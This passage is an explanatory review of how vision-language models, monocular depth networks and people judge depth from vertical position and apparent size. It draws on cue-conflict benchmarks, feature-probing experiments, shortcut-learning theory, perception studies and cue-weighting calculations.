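Haze, shading and the room still gave correct information about depth. In the vertical conflicts, the closer object had to hang in the air, because if it stood on the floor, its lower edge would be lower in the image than the farther object's.

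Zou and Marttinen also picked 947 pairs of objects of the same four kinds from SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor photographs with depth measured by a sensor. In a vertical-conflict pair, the closer object's centre is higher than the other's by at least 7% of the image height, and the larger object covers at most 1.35 times as many pixels as the smaller one.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for nine of the models.

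| Model | Rendered: consistent | Rendered: size conflict | Rendered: vertical conflict | Photographs: consistent | Photographs: size conflict | Photographs: vertical conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95.4 | 54.8 | 34.8 | 88.2 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.2 | 34.6 | 45.0 | 89.2 | 75.6 | 69.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6 | 42.0 | 7.4 | 86.2 | 53.1 | 46.5 |
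| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 97.6 | 43.8 | 48.8 | 89.5 | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 44.2 | 23.2 | 84.6 | 66.5 | 54.9 |
| InternVL3-38B | 98.4 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98.4 | 43.2 | 34.0 | 85.2 | 60.3 | 39.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6 | 32.6 | 46.8 | 86.9 | 64.1 | 52.8 |

When size and position both indicated the correct answer, every model in the table was right in at least 93% of the rendered scenes. One misleading cue brought most of them below 50%. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B chose the lower object in almost every vertical conflict. SpaceThinker, a model with extra training on spatial reasoning, scored 51.8% and 32.4% in the two types of conflict.

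As Zou and Marttinen made the farther object look larger while keeping the depths fixed, the models became increasingly likely to label it as closer. Lowering it in the picture had a similar effect.

Position misled eight of the eleven models more than size did, but this count depends on how strong the researchers made each conflict. Differences in height and size have no common unit, so scenes with larger size differences and smaller height differences could have given a different result.

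In rendered scenes, the largest versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma-4 each did worse than their smallest counterparts on size conflicts but better on vertical ones, though InternVL3's vertical improvement was only one point. The larger models therefore seem to rely more on size and somewhat less on position in these scenes. In photographs, they did better on both kinds of conflict.

All the models handled conflicts in photographs better than the rendered results would suggest, which Zou and Marttinen attribute to milder conflicts. In the same photographs, position was right more often than size (76.3% against 58.1% of clear cases). A model trained on similar pictures could therefore learn to rely more on position than on size, although these percentages don't prove that the preference arose this way.

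### Correct depth order behind a wrong answer

As mentioned earlier, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's features found the closer object in 99.0% of rendered vertical conflicts, while the model's answers were right in 42.8%. To build the probe, Zou and Marttinen averaged the visual tokens inside each object's outline, giving c_A and c_B, and trained a linear classifier on the difference. They trained it on the decorrelated scenes, where neither size nor position alone predicts depth. The classifier supplies a direction v in the model's feature space, and the sign of

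z = v · (c_A − c_B)

shows which object the features mark as closer.

The 99.0% may overstate how well the model had worked out the scene. The rendered rooms contain haze that thickens with distance and a light at the camera, so far objects differ from near ones in colour and brightness. A probe can learn to read depth from that difference, but it would have been of little use to a model trained mostly on ordinary indoor pictures. The gap between the sign of z and the model's answers was much smaller in photographs, where the sign was right in 82.6% of vertical conflicts and the answers in 75.0%. Replacing the photographs with plain grey images lowered the 82.6% to 40.3%, so the signal came from the picture.

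To test whether the model uses this signal, Zou and Marttinen also changed the features. If z marked object A as closer, they added a multiple of v to A's tokens and subtracted it from B's, and otherwise they did the reverse. They chose the sign without using true depths. In rendered scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4% in vertical conflicts and from 50.2% to 90.8% in size conflicts. Using random directions instead of v had almost no effect. Telling the model to ignore the two cues lowered its accuracy in vertical conflicts to 36.0%, and supplying a predicted depth map raised it only to 51.8%.

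The language model can therefore use this signal when it is strong enough. But the added vector was as long as an average token, far larger than anything an ordinary picture would produce, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how much the signal matters at its normal strength. Adding the vector also didn't work in every case. InternVL3-38B improved only from 24.2% to 32.2% in rendered vertical conflicts, and Gemma-4-31B got worse on photographs. On CV-Bench, a standard benchmark of photographs, the change lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's depth accuracy from 95.7% to 93.5%.

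### A corridor with objects on the ceiling

On a ceiling, unlike on a floor, farther objects appear lower in the picture. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) used this in *Why Far Looks Up* to build SpatialTunnel, a set of rendered corridors with a square cross-section and the camera on the central axis. Each corridor contains two objects at fixed depths. They moved each object around the floor, walls and ceiling in 16 steps, which gave 256 arrangements, and rendered every arrangement 12 times with different colours, shapes, sizes and lighting.

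The corridor's vanishing point is at the centre of the picture, so an object appears closer to the centre as it gets farther away, wherever it is attached. A model that judged depth by how close objects appear to the vanishing point would do well in all the arrangements, but one that assumed that higher objects are farther away would fail whenever the farther object was lower in the picture.

The table shows the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers. "Extra examples" are questions about spatial relations that Min and colleagues used to train the model further.

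| Model | Farther object higher | Farther object lower |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.3 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2 million extra examples | 68.1 | 33.5 |
| Molmo-7B | 71.8 | 43.4 |
| Molmo-7B, 2 million extra examples | 79.5 | 67.3 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 51.0 | 41.9 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 400,000 extra examples | 97.1 | 60.7 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2 million extra examples | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 95.8 | 90.9 |
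| GPT-5.2 | 67.3 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 98.0 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5 | 93.3 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B followed the cruder rule, and training on 2 million examples didn't fix this. NVILA-Lite-2B first improved mainly in arrangements where the rule worked, then caught up in the others with more training. Min and colleagues' results are mixed on whether the bias grows with more training data, although they write that it does. Letting GPT-5.2 reason before answering removed most of its errors.

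Ordinary benchmarks hide this weakness because they contain few exceptions. In EmbSpatial-Bench, which uses indoor scenes, the farther object is clearly higher in the image in 80.9% of the depth questions and clearly lower in 10.7%. Even Qwen3-VL-235B scored 73.3% when the farther object was higher and 41.7% when it was lower.

Min and colleagues tested size with another version of the corridor, in which the depths stayed fixed while the farther object grew from a third of the nearer one's size to three times it. As it grew, the probability that Molmo-7B gave to the right answer fell from 0.89 to 0.64 in the version trained on 2 million extra examples. For NVILA-Lite-2B with the same training, it fell from 0.90 to 0.69. Before the extra training, Molmo-7B's probability fell only from 0.61 to 0.55, so the model had become both better at the task and more sensitive to size. Qwen2.5-VL-3B stayed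 near 0.5 throughout, because it could hardly do the task at any size.

### Changing the row without changing the picture

An image encoder gives each patch a code for its row and column. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) reversed the row codes from top to bottom without changing any pixels. This changed 43.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to 314 depth questions from CV-Bench, while reversing the column codes changed 19.7%.

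Reversing the rows changed 51.0% of the answers that had followed the rule that higher means farther, compared with 17.2% of those that had gone against it. However, randomly shuffling the rows pushed answers in the same direction, so Cui and colleagues conclude only that the model needs intact row codes to use the cue. The effect was weaker in the 3B version, and the pattern did not reappear on EmbSpatial-Bench.

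They also compared how often the 7B model followed the rule with how often the rule was right, and both figures were 84.9%. So the model did not overuse the cue on these photographs, although it often failed to recognise the exceptions.

### One cue at a time

Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos also showed their single-cue scenes to twelve vision-language models, with a red circle marking the odd object among the five. For a baseline, they compared the median depths that Depth Anything V2 predicted inside the objects' outlines. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in rendered scenes, averaged over all strengths of each cue.

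| Only cue present | Average of 12 vision-language models | GPT-4.1-mini | Depth Anything V2, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical position | 53.7 | 72.3 | 99.4 |
| Apparent size | 53.6 | 62.8 | 90.8 |
| Familiar size | 50.4 | 48.5 | 59.0 |
| Haze | 48.6 | 46.6 | 58.5 |
| Focus blur | 49.4 | 48.0 | 55.7 |
| Texture gradient | 48.8 | 47.9 | 54.3 |
| Light and shadow | 48.9 | 48.8 | 51.2 |
| Occlusion | 48.9 | 49.1 | 47.0 |

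The ninth cue, linear perspective, can't appear alone, because the camera has to be raised to show the ground, which also introduces vertical position as a cue. Adding texture to the ground in those views raised accuracy by about 5 points.

Position and size were the only cues that clearly helped GPT-4.1-mini, and they also worked best for the depth network. The other scores are hard to interpret because many of the models were barely responding to the picture. BLIP2 almost always answered "near", and VILA1.5 mostly chose whichever option came first. Rewording the question, for example from "closer or farther" to "in front or behind", affected the answers more than changing the cue did. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports another failure, in judging a surface's slant from texture alone.

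These results look much worse than Zou and Marttinen's, whose models were nearly always right when both cues agreed. Most of Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos's models were older or smaller, and the task was to compare one object with four others. Even in photographs with several natural cues, their models averaged 60.5%, while Depth Anything V2 scored 93.8%.

### Newer models

Size did not mislead Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash or Grok 4.7 in the rendered scenes of *CueClash*. The closer object covered fewer pixels in half of the questions about which object was closer, and this made practically no difference to accuracy. But every object stood on the ground, and the object lower in the image was always closer, so the models could have answered every question from position.

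CV-Bench gives a rough test of whether position misleads models in photographs. In 88 of its 600 depth questions, the object whose bottom edge is lower in the picture is farther away. Opus 5.5 answered about 90% of these correctly, GPT-5.5 about 80% and Gemini about 77%, which is 10, 18 and 22 percentage points lower than their accuracy on the other questions. These questions were 15% of the test but accounted for 60% to 82% of the three models' errors. Misleading size had no reliable effect. The 88 photographs may also be harder in other ways, so *CueClash* treats the drops in accuracy as an upper limit on the influence of position.

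A small set of rendered scenes with objects on pedestals supports this caution. In 16 questions, height in the picture pointed to the wrong object, yet two of the models answered all 16 correctly and the third answered 15. The visible pedestals may explain the difference, because the point where a pedestal meets the floor still gives the correct distance. The models might have trouble only when the picture doesn't clearly show what an object is standing on.

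### How far the comparison with depth networks goes

Shrinking a pasted car did not change its estimated distance in any of the 2019 tests, whereas misleading size led most of Zou and Marttinen's models to the wrong object. This may be partly because the tests differed. The shrunken car still touched the road at a visible point, so its position indicated a definite distance. In the size conflicts, both objects sat at the same height in the picture, so position did not distinguish them. A system that used size only to break ties in position would ignore the shrunken car's size and still fail the size conflicts. The frontier models' results fit this account, since size had no effect on them when position gave the answer.

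Having a model choose which of two objects is closer also magnifies small influences. The depth network in the earlier example gives size a tenth of the weight and position the rest. If two objects sit at the same height in the picture and one looks half as large, the network would place the smaller-looking one about 7% farther away. That difference is easy to miss in a depth map, but it would decide every answer in a test of which object is closer. Running depth networks on Zou and Marttinen's scenes and ranking the two objects by their median depth would make the results comparable with those of vision-language models.

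The preference for position carries over better, but "position" is less exact here. For the pasted cars, it meant the point where the car touched the ground, and the networks roughly followed the position formula. Zou and Marttinen measured the height of an object's centre, and many of their objects hung in the air. Their models need only the rule of thumb that lower means closer. Ordering two objects by depth doesn't show whether a model has taken the horizon or the camera's height into account.

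Language may also give these models knowledge that a depth network has to learn from pictures. A model trained on text about microwaves may have learned roughly how tall they are, which the size formula requires. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked twelve open models for the real dimensions of objects in photographs. The best were within 10% of the true value in 30.8% of cases, compared with 36.9% for a language model given only the question. The estimates depended more on what the object was than on its size in the picture. Changing how large an object looked shifted the estimates in no consistent direction, but showing a different object in its place significantly lowered accuracy in eight of the twelve models.

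Meivar and colleagues did not ask about distance, so we don't know whether a model would combine this knowledge with apparent size to judge how far away something is. The models Zou and Marttinen tested could not do this with plain shapes, because a cylinder can be any size. They could do it with a photograph of a mug in front of a sofa, and all nine models in the table did better on size conflicts in photographs than in rendered scenes. Familiar size could be part of the reason, but the photographs also differed from the rendered scenes in the strength of the conflict and in the other cues available.

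## Is reliance on vertical position a shortcut?

On KITTI's roads and in most indoor photographs, the lower of two objects in the image is usually closer to the camera, so a network that relies on vertical position is usually right. The rule could still be a shortcut, because shortcuts also usually work until conditions change.

### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules that a network could learn into four groups:

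- rules that fail even on the training images
- rules that work on the training images but fail on new images of the same kind
- shortcuts, which work on new images of the same kind but fail on images that differ systematically
- the intended solution, which works on all of these

Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training images showed that shape was the right basis for the answer, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the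 eye of the beholder".

Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, note that researchers use several names for this problem, including the three in their title. Vertical position's link with distance follows from geometry, so it isn't spurious, but a feature can be a shortcut without being spurious. Texture is a real attribute of objects, yet Geirhos and colleagues note that it misleads classifiers that ignore shape, as it did with the clock-covered aeroplane. A depth network could make the same kind of mistake by judging an object's distance only from its vertical position in the image.

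### Applying the definition to vertical position

Networks that use vertical position do well on KITTI's training and test images, so they meet the first half of the definition. The second half is harder to apply, because a network can use either the image row alone, which assumes KITTI's horizon, or the distance below the horizon in each image. The table gives the estimates each rule would produce for a car 20 m away, using KITTI's focal length and camera height and an assumed car height of 1.5 m.

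| What changes | Image row alone | Distance below visible horizon | Apparent size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| Camera pitches down by 1 degree | 25 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| Camera is half a metre higher | 15 m | 15 m | 20 m |
| Car hangs half a metre above the road | 29 m | 29 m | 20 m |
| Vehicle is a 2 m van that looks like a car | 20 m | 20 m | 15 m |

Every rule fails somewhere. If one failure were enough, all pictorial cues would be shortcuts and the word would be of little use.

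Geirhos and colleagues recommend test images that differ clearly from the training images, have a well-defined right answer and are difficult for most current models. The shrunken cars don't meet the second condition, since the picture can correctly be read as showing a half-metre car 20 m away. Tilting the camera does, because a slight turn hardly changes the distance to a car. The four driving networks registered only part of the tilt, and their distance estimates shifted. The evidence that they use a shortcut therefore comes mainly from the tilted images, although the pasted cars are the better-known result.

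On this evidence, relying on the image row alone is a shortcut. Distance below the visible horizon is a much more reliable cue to depth, though using it still requires knowing the camera's height. MonoDepth's behavior was between the two, since the horizon in its depth maps moved by 60% to 70% of the true shift.

The definition also leaves open whether a network should respond to apparent size. Geirhos and colleagues note that ignoring some evidence can be useful, as when a network that recognises cats ignores where in the picture the cat is. When a network ignores evidence it needs, they call this excessive invariance. Whether a depth network needs apparent size depends on how much size would add to the depth information it already gets from position. Experiments on people, who have both cues, give a standard of comparison.

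### How people use the ground

People rely heavily on the ground to judge distance. On flat terrain they are accurate up to 20 m, but without the ground they can judge an object's distance only up to 2 or 3 m (Ooi, He and Wu, 2004, *Perceiving distance accurately by a directional process of integrating ground information*).

Brenner and Smeets, in *Depth Perception*, describe the geometry for a person standing on a level floor. If the eyes are at height v and an object on the floor lies at an angle h below the horizontal, its distance is

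d = v/tan(h).

This is the position formula with an angle in place of a number of pixels. Brenner and Smeets calculate that height in the visual field is often a more precise cue than comparing the views of the two eyes. If the eye can resolve a sixtieth of a degree, an observer can use height to tell which of two marks on the floor is closer when they are about 1 cm apart and several metres away. Judging the actual distance is harder, because the observer also has to know where the horizontal is.

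In a 2001 experiment by Ooi, Wu and He, people wore prisms that made everything look lower than it was. They underestimated distances, as the formula predicts. After they adapted to the prisms and took them off, they overestimated distances, because their sense of eye level had shifted down and objects on the ground seemed closer to eye level. Van Dijk and de Croon take this to mean that people measure the angle from the eye level they expect, not from the horizon they see.

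Prisms also make the ground look tilted, which complicates the result. Williams and Durgin (2015), in *Direct manipulation of perceived angular declination affects perceived size and distance*, avoided this with a pair of lenses that shrank vertical angles to 71% of their true size but left the horizon in place. For someone whose eyes are 1.6 m above the floor, an object 6 m away lies 14.9 degrees below the horizontal. The lenses reduce this to 10.7 degrees, the angle for an object 8.5 m away, about 41% farther.

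They draped a classroom in black felt to hide the floor's texture and objects of familiar size, then asked people to throw a beanbag at a target on the floor. People threw it 3.7 m on average without the lenses and 4.9 m with them, an increase of 32%. Both averages fell short of the target, probably because the apparatus restricted the throw. Spoken estimates of the distance rose by 23%, but with so few participants the increase could have been due to chance.

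Williams and Durgin also cite a virtual-reality experiment by Messing and Durgin, in which lowering the visible horizon by 1.5 degrees changed people's distance judgements as predicted. So people use the visible horizon in at least some settings, as well as a sense of eye level.

The prism results resemble the networks' errors with tilted cameras. Both people and networks have learned where the horizon usually is, and their distance estimates are wrong when it is elsewhere. But people recalibrate while wearing the prisms, and their sense of balance can indicate eye level even in a windowless room. A depth network can use only the image and what it learned in training.

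### Size still matters to people

People still use size when they rely on the ground. Sousa, Smeets and Brenner showed this with cubes of unknown size in *Does size matter?* (2012), which van Dijk and de Croon cite.

Brenner and Smeets suggest that people consider some sizes more likely than others, based on experience with similar objects. This fits an earlier experiment by Sousa, Brenner and Smeets (2011), who showed people virtual cubes in complete darkness. Most people judged smaller cubes to be farther away, and they relied on size twice as much when the cubes varied little in size from trial to trial.

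In *The effect of variability in other objects' sizes*, Sousa, Smeets and Brenner (2012) studied which objects influence this expectation. People pointed with an unseen finger at simulated red cubes about 45 cm away. Cubes with 1.0 cm and 1.2 cm sides appeared at the same 60 positions, so the average difference in pointing distance between them measured the effect of size. On other trials, people pointed at blue cubes or rotated red ones. People gave less weight to the size of the original red cubes when these other cubes ranged from 0.5 to 3 cm than when they all measured 1.1 cm. Nearby cubes that people never had to point at made no significant difference.

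People also use their knowledge of specific objects to judge distance. In *Familiar size affects the perceived size and distance of real objects*, participants viewed Rubik's cubes and dice, each in two sizes, in a dark tunnel without other pictorial cues. Familiar size affected the distances they reported even when they looked with both eyes.

These experiments mostly used small objects within a few metres, often in the dark, so they don't establish how much size would affect a driver's judgement of the distance to a car on a sunlit road. But they do show that people rely on size more or less depending on how well it has predicted distance. No such adjustment appeared in the four driving networks.

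### Weighting cues by their reliability

A standard rule describes how much weight each cue deserves. Suppose position and size give two estimates of a distance, Z_p and Z_s, with independent errors. The variance σ² of an estimate is the square of its typical error. The most precise weighted average is

Z = w·Z_p + (1 − w)·Z_s, with w = (1/σ_p²)/(1/σ_p² + 1/σ_s²),

so each cue's weight is proportional to one over its variance. Brenner and Smeets note that psychologists often call this optimal cue combination.

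This example assumes that a car is 20 m from KITTI's camera, that the camera has a focal length of 721 pixels and a height of 1.65 m, and that car heights vary by 10%.

1. The size formula multiplies by the assumed height of the car, so its estimate has a typical error of 10%, or 2 m.
2. The car meets the road 59.5 pixels below the horizon. If the observer knows the horizon to within 2 pixels, the position estimate has a typical error of 2/59.5 = 3.36%, or 0.67 m.
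3. With both errors in percent, position earns a weight of (1/3.36²)/(1/3.36² + 1/10²) = 0.90.
4. If the camera's pitch is uncertain by 2 degrees, the horizon is uncertain by about 25 pixels. The position error grows to 42%, and the weight of position falls to 0.05.

The next table extends the calculation to other amounts of uncertainty and to a car twice as far away.

| Uncertainty in horizon | Equivalent pitch | Weight of position at 20 m | Weight of position at 40 m |
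|---|---|---|---|
| 2 px | 0.2° | 90% | 69% |
| 6 px | 0.5° | 50% | 20% |
| 13 px | 1° | 18% | 5% |
| 25 px | 2° | 5% | 1% |

At 20 m, half a degree of uncertainty makes a car's size as useful as its vertical position. Less uncertainty is needed for cars farther away, because their wheels are closer to the horizon and the same error in pixels changes the estimated distance more.

The calculation leaves out errors in measuring the car's height and contact point in the image. It also treats the two estimates as independent, although a misplaced contact point would make both wrong. The percentages are only rough for large errors. A 25-pixel error in the horizon puts the car at 14 m or 35 m, depending on the direction of the error, and these are far from symmetrical around the true distance. Averaging disparities instead of distances removes this last problem and gives nearly the same weights.

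The rule also assumes that the cues disagree only because of ordinary measurement error. If the observer has reason to doubt an assumption behind one cue, that cue should get less weight. Brenner and Smeets report mixed evidence that people do this. When judging the slant of a surface, people shifted towards two-eyed cues only when the conflict with pictorial cues was extremely large.

### A good observer compared with the networks

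An observer that followed this rule would have treated many of the pasted cars much as the networks did. With a level camera and an accurately known horizon, the rule gives size only a tenth of the weight at 20 m. A car shrunk to a relative distance of 1.3 would be 1.15 m tall if it stood at 20 m, and it should look only 3% farther away. At a relative distance of 3.0, the car would be half a metre tall, more than six standard deviations shorter than the average car. A sensible observer would conclude that it isn't an ordinary car and disregard familiar size.

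The zero response to size is therefore weak evidence of a fault, at least for nearby cars. More distant cars would be a better test. At 40 m, size should get 31% of the weight, so a car shrunk as if it were 1.3 times as far away should look about 9% farther away. Van Dijk and de Croon combined cars from all original distances in their results. Separating near cars from far ones could show whether the networks give size more weight at longer distances, as they should.

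When the camera is tilted, the networks judge distance differently from a good observer. If the horizon is visible, a good observer takes its new row in the image into account. If it isn't, the observer uses size, which a small tilt barely affects. Either method gives roughly the right distance.

In van Dijk and de Croon's most extreme crops, the horizon moved by 30 pixels. MonoDepth registered only about 71% of that shift, leaving an error of about 9 pixels. If the network calculates distance from vertical position using this horizon, it places a car that is 20 m away at 17 m or 23 m, depending on the direction of the shift. The cropping left the cars' apparent size unchanged, so an observer that knew its horizon might be 9 pixels off would give size about 70% of the weight, which would reduce the error to roughly 1 m.

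The networks' weights were reasonable for KITTI, where the horizon moved by only about 10 pixels either way, but training on those images did not prepare them for a tilt of two or three degrees. Their reliance on vertical position is still a shortcut, because they apply a rule that suits the training images to images where one of its assumptions no longer holds, and a better rule was available.

The label "shortcut" therefore fits the partly built-in horizon better than the use of ground contact. Teaching a network to find the horizon, and to use size when it can't, would address the errors that researchers have measured without removing a precise cue that people depend on, as teaching it to ignore the ground would.

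### Training images or convolution

Van Dijk and de Croon proposed two causes, the lack of variation in KITTI's images and convolution's difficulty with changes of scale, but tested neither. Comparing their four networks can't separate the two causes, because all four were convolutional and were trained on KITTI.

The calculation above suggests why a network trained on KITTI gains little from learning about size. For the car at 20 m with a well-known horizon, position alone has a typical error of 0.67 m. Combining it with size reduces this only to 0.64 m, and requires the network to learn the usual heights of cars, vans and pedestrians. If the horizon were uncertain by 25 pixels, adding size would cut the typical error from 8.4 m to about 2 m, so the network would gain much more from learning those heights.

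Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar tendency in networks generally. Standard training methods favour simple rules, and the usual error measure for classifiers tends to stop a network learning more once it has found one simple predictor. They compare this with the blocking effect, in which an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food may then fail to learn that a second signal predicts it equally well. The comparison fits depth networks less closely, because their error measures keep rewarding small improvements in the distance estimates.

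Some experimental evidence also points to the training images. With the same network design, DenseDepth did better on the plain cylinders after training on indoor photographs than after training on KITTI. Indoor networks trained on varied camera poses were also more accurate on unusual poses, but this doesn't show which cue they used.

Varying only the camera's pitch in training might not make a network use size, because the network can learn to track the horizon whenever it is visible and keep using position. Varying the camera's height is more promising, because the position formula gives distance only as a multiple of that height. If the height is uncertain by 20%, the position estimate has an error of at least 20%, and position gets only about a fifth of the weight even when the horizon is known exactly. A network could still infer the camera's height from other cues, such as lane width,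 but it would then be using familiar size.

The case for convolution is weaker. Convolution may make size hard to learn, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that it also makes location harder to use. They write that a convolutional network could not have learned the rule about where stars and moons appear. By the same reasoning, convolutional depth networks ought to struggle with vertical position, but they don't. They can probably infer it from other parts of the image, such as the appearance of the road or the edge of the frame.

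DenseDepth is also convolutional, so its results on the cylinders suggest that convolutional networks can use size. A transformer architecture doesn't guarantee that a model will use size. Misleading position lowered accuracy more than misleading size in most of the vision-language models that Zou and Marttinen tested, though those models were doing a different task. Depth Anything V2 can order objects by size alone, but it differs from the 2019 networks in both architecture and training images, so its results don't show which of the two explains the difference.

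A direct way to test whether the fixed camera or convolution causes the reliance on vertical position would be to train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same rendered roads, each once with a fixed camera and once with a camera at many heights, and then paste in shrunken and raised cars. Both networks should start to respond to size when the camera height varies if the fixed camera is the cause, but only the transformer should if convolution is. Van Dijk and de Croon left to future work the related question of whether networks can learn other cues when position becomes unreliable.

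More data of the usual kind may not stop networks from relying on vertical position. Geirhos and colleagues note that opportunities for shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset grows, because large datasets have regularities too. Internet photographs, for example, come from many cameras, but people hold most of those cameras nearly level.

### Do networks make the same errors as people?

Yuki Kubota and Taiki Fukiage, of the Japanese company NTT, compare the mistakes people and networks make when estimating the distances of the same points in ordinary photographs, without changing any cues.

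In *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) asked 742 people to estimate the distance in metres to marked points in 654 indoor images from NYU Depth v2. Each image had eight points, and each point received about 19 answers. The researchers then ran 64 depth networks on the same images.

Two sets of estimates can agree simply because both are accurate. To measure agreement in the errors, Kubota and Fukiage use a partial correlation, which removes the part of the agreement that true depth explains:

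r = (r₁₂ − r₁·r₂)/√((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two sets, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with true depth. When the researchers split the participants into two groups, the groups' averages correlated at 0.895 with each other and at 0.674 with true depth. The formula gives 0.81, so people make very similar mistakes.

To find out what these mistakes are, Kubota and Fukiage fitted people's answers with

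answer ≈ a_z·Z^γ + a_x·x + a_y·y + b,

where Z is the true depth and x and y are the point's coordinates in the picture, each running from −1 to 1. The exponent γ is the same for all images, while the other four numbers differ from image to image:

- γ describes how much people compress large distances. It came out at 0.54. In a simpler fit to all the answers at once, people placed a point 1 m away at about 1.6 m and a point 9 m away at about 7 m.
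- a_z and b stretch and shift all the depths in an image.
- a_x tilts the scene sideways, so that one side seems closer. Its average was near zero.
- a_y tilts the scene from bottom to top. Its average was −2.03 m, so at equal true depth people judged a point at the bottom of the picture to be about 4 m closer than one at the top.

Whatever this formula can't explain counts as residual error. The fit accounted for 98.5% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 71.5% for a fit that adjusted only scale and shift. The full formula has four adjustable numbers for the eight points in each image, so its close fit is less impressive than it sounds. True depth and height in the picture also tend to rise together indoors, so the fit may not separate their effects cleanly. Still, the bias is in the direction one would expect if people assume that lower points are closer, and earlier experiments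 with artificial images also found it.

Most networks' errors had a partial correlation of 0.15 to 0.2 with people's, and the highest reached about 0.4. Nearly all networks trained on NYU Depth v2 were more accurate than people. Those trained on a single outdoor dataset tended to be less accurate and to make less human-like errors. Kubota and Fukiage conclude that more accurate networks resembled people more closely, both in how they stretched and tilted scenes and in their residual errors.

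Kubota and Fukiage's later study, *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025), changes this conclusion. They collected new human judgements at 16 points in each of 654 images from NYU Depth v2 and 652 from KITTI, and compared them with the predictions of 69 networks. This time, for each image, they applied scale-and-shift alignment to both the human and network data and calculated the partial correlation. They did not separate the errors into tilts and residuals.

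The most human-like networks were of intermediate accuracy on both datasets. The most accurate networks made errors similar to one another's but not to people's. Kubota and Fukiage (2026), in the conference talk *Benchmarking Human and DNN Biases in Monocular Depth Estimation*, report that similarity to people rose with accuracy up to about human level and then fell, more strongly on KITTI than on NYU Depth v2. A rise over most of the range could explain why the first study found that accuracy and similarity increased together, although the change in method may also have contributed.

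They suggest that the best networks may rely on cues specific to each dataset, while people use more general rules. That would fit the idea of a shortcut, and vertical position under KITTI's fixed camera is an obvious candidate for such a cue. But the fall could have a simpler cause. As a network becomes more accurate, it stops making the large errors it shared with people, and its remaining errors may come from blurred edges or from mistakes in the measured depth. Every accurate network would appear to make the same error wherever the sensor was wrong.

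A network's similarity to people also depended on the dataset. Similarity scores on the indoor and road datasets had a correlation of only 0.28, so a network that made human-like errors indoors often didn't make them on the road.

In the comparison, convolutional networks, transformers and mixtures of the two did not rank consistently by how human-like their errors were. Networks trained on NYU Depth v2 often made more human-like errors than versions of the same design trained on KITTI, even when tested on KITTI, though several designs showed the reverse. This is a further hint that training images matter, but Kubota and Fukiage caution that a network can make human-like errors while using different cues from people.

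People tend to judge the lower parts of a picture as too close. In example images from both datasets, the networks' estimates showed this bias less consistently. So networks use vertical position but don't necessarily exaggerate it as people do. A few examples can't establish how general this difference is. Fitting a_y to each network's errors on KITTI, and again after tilting the camera, would measure the bias directly.
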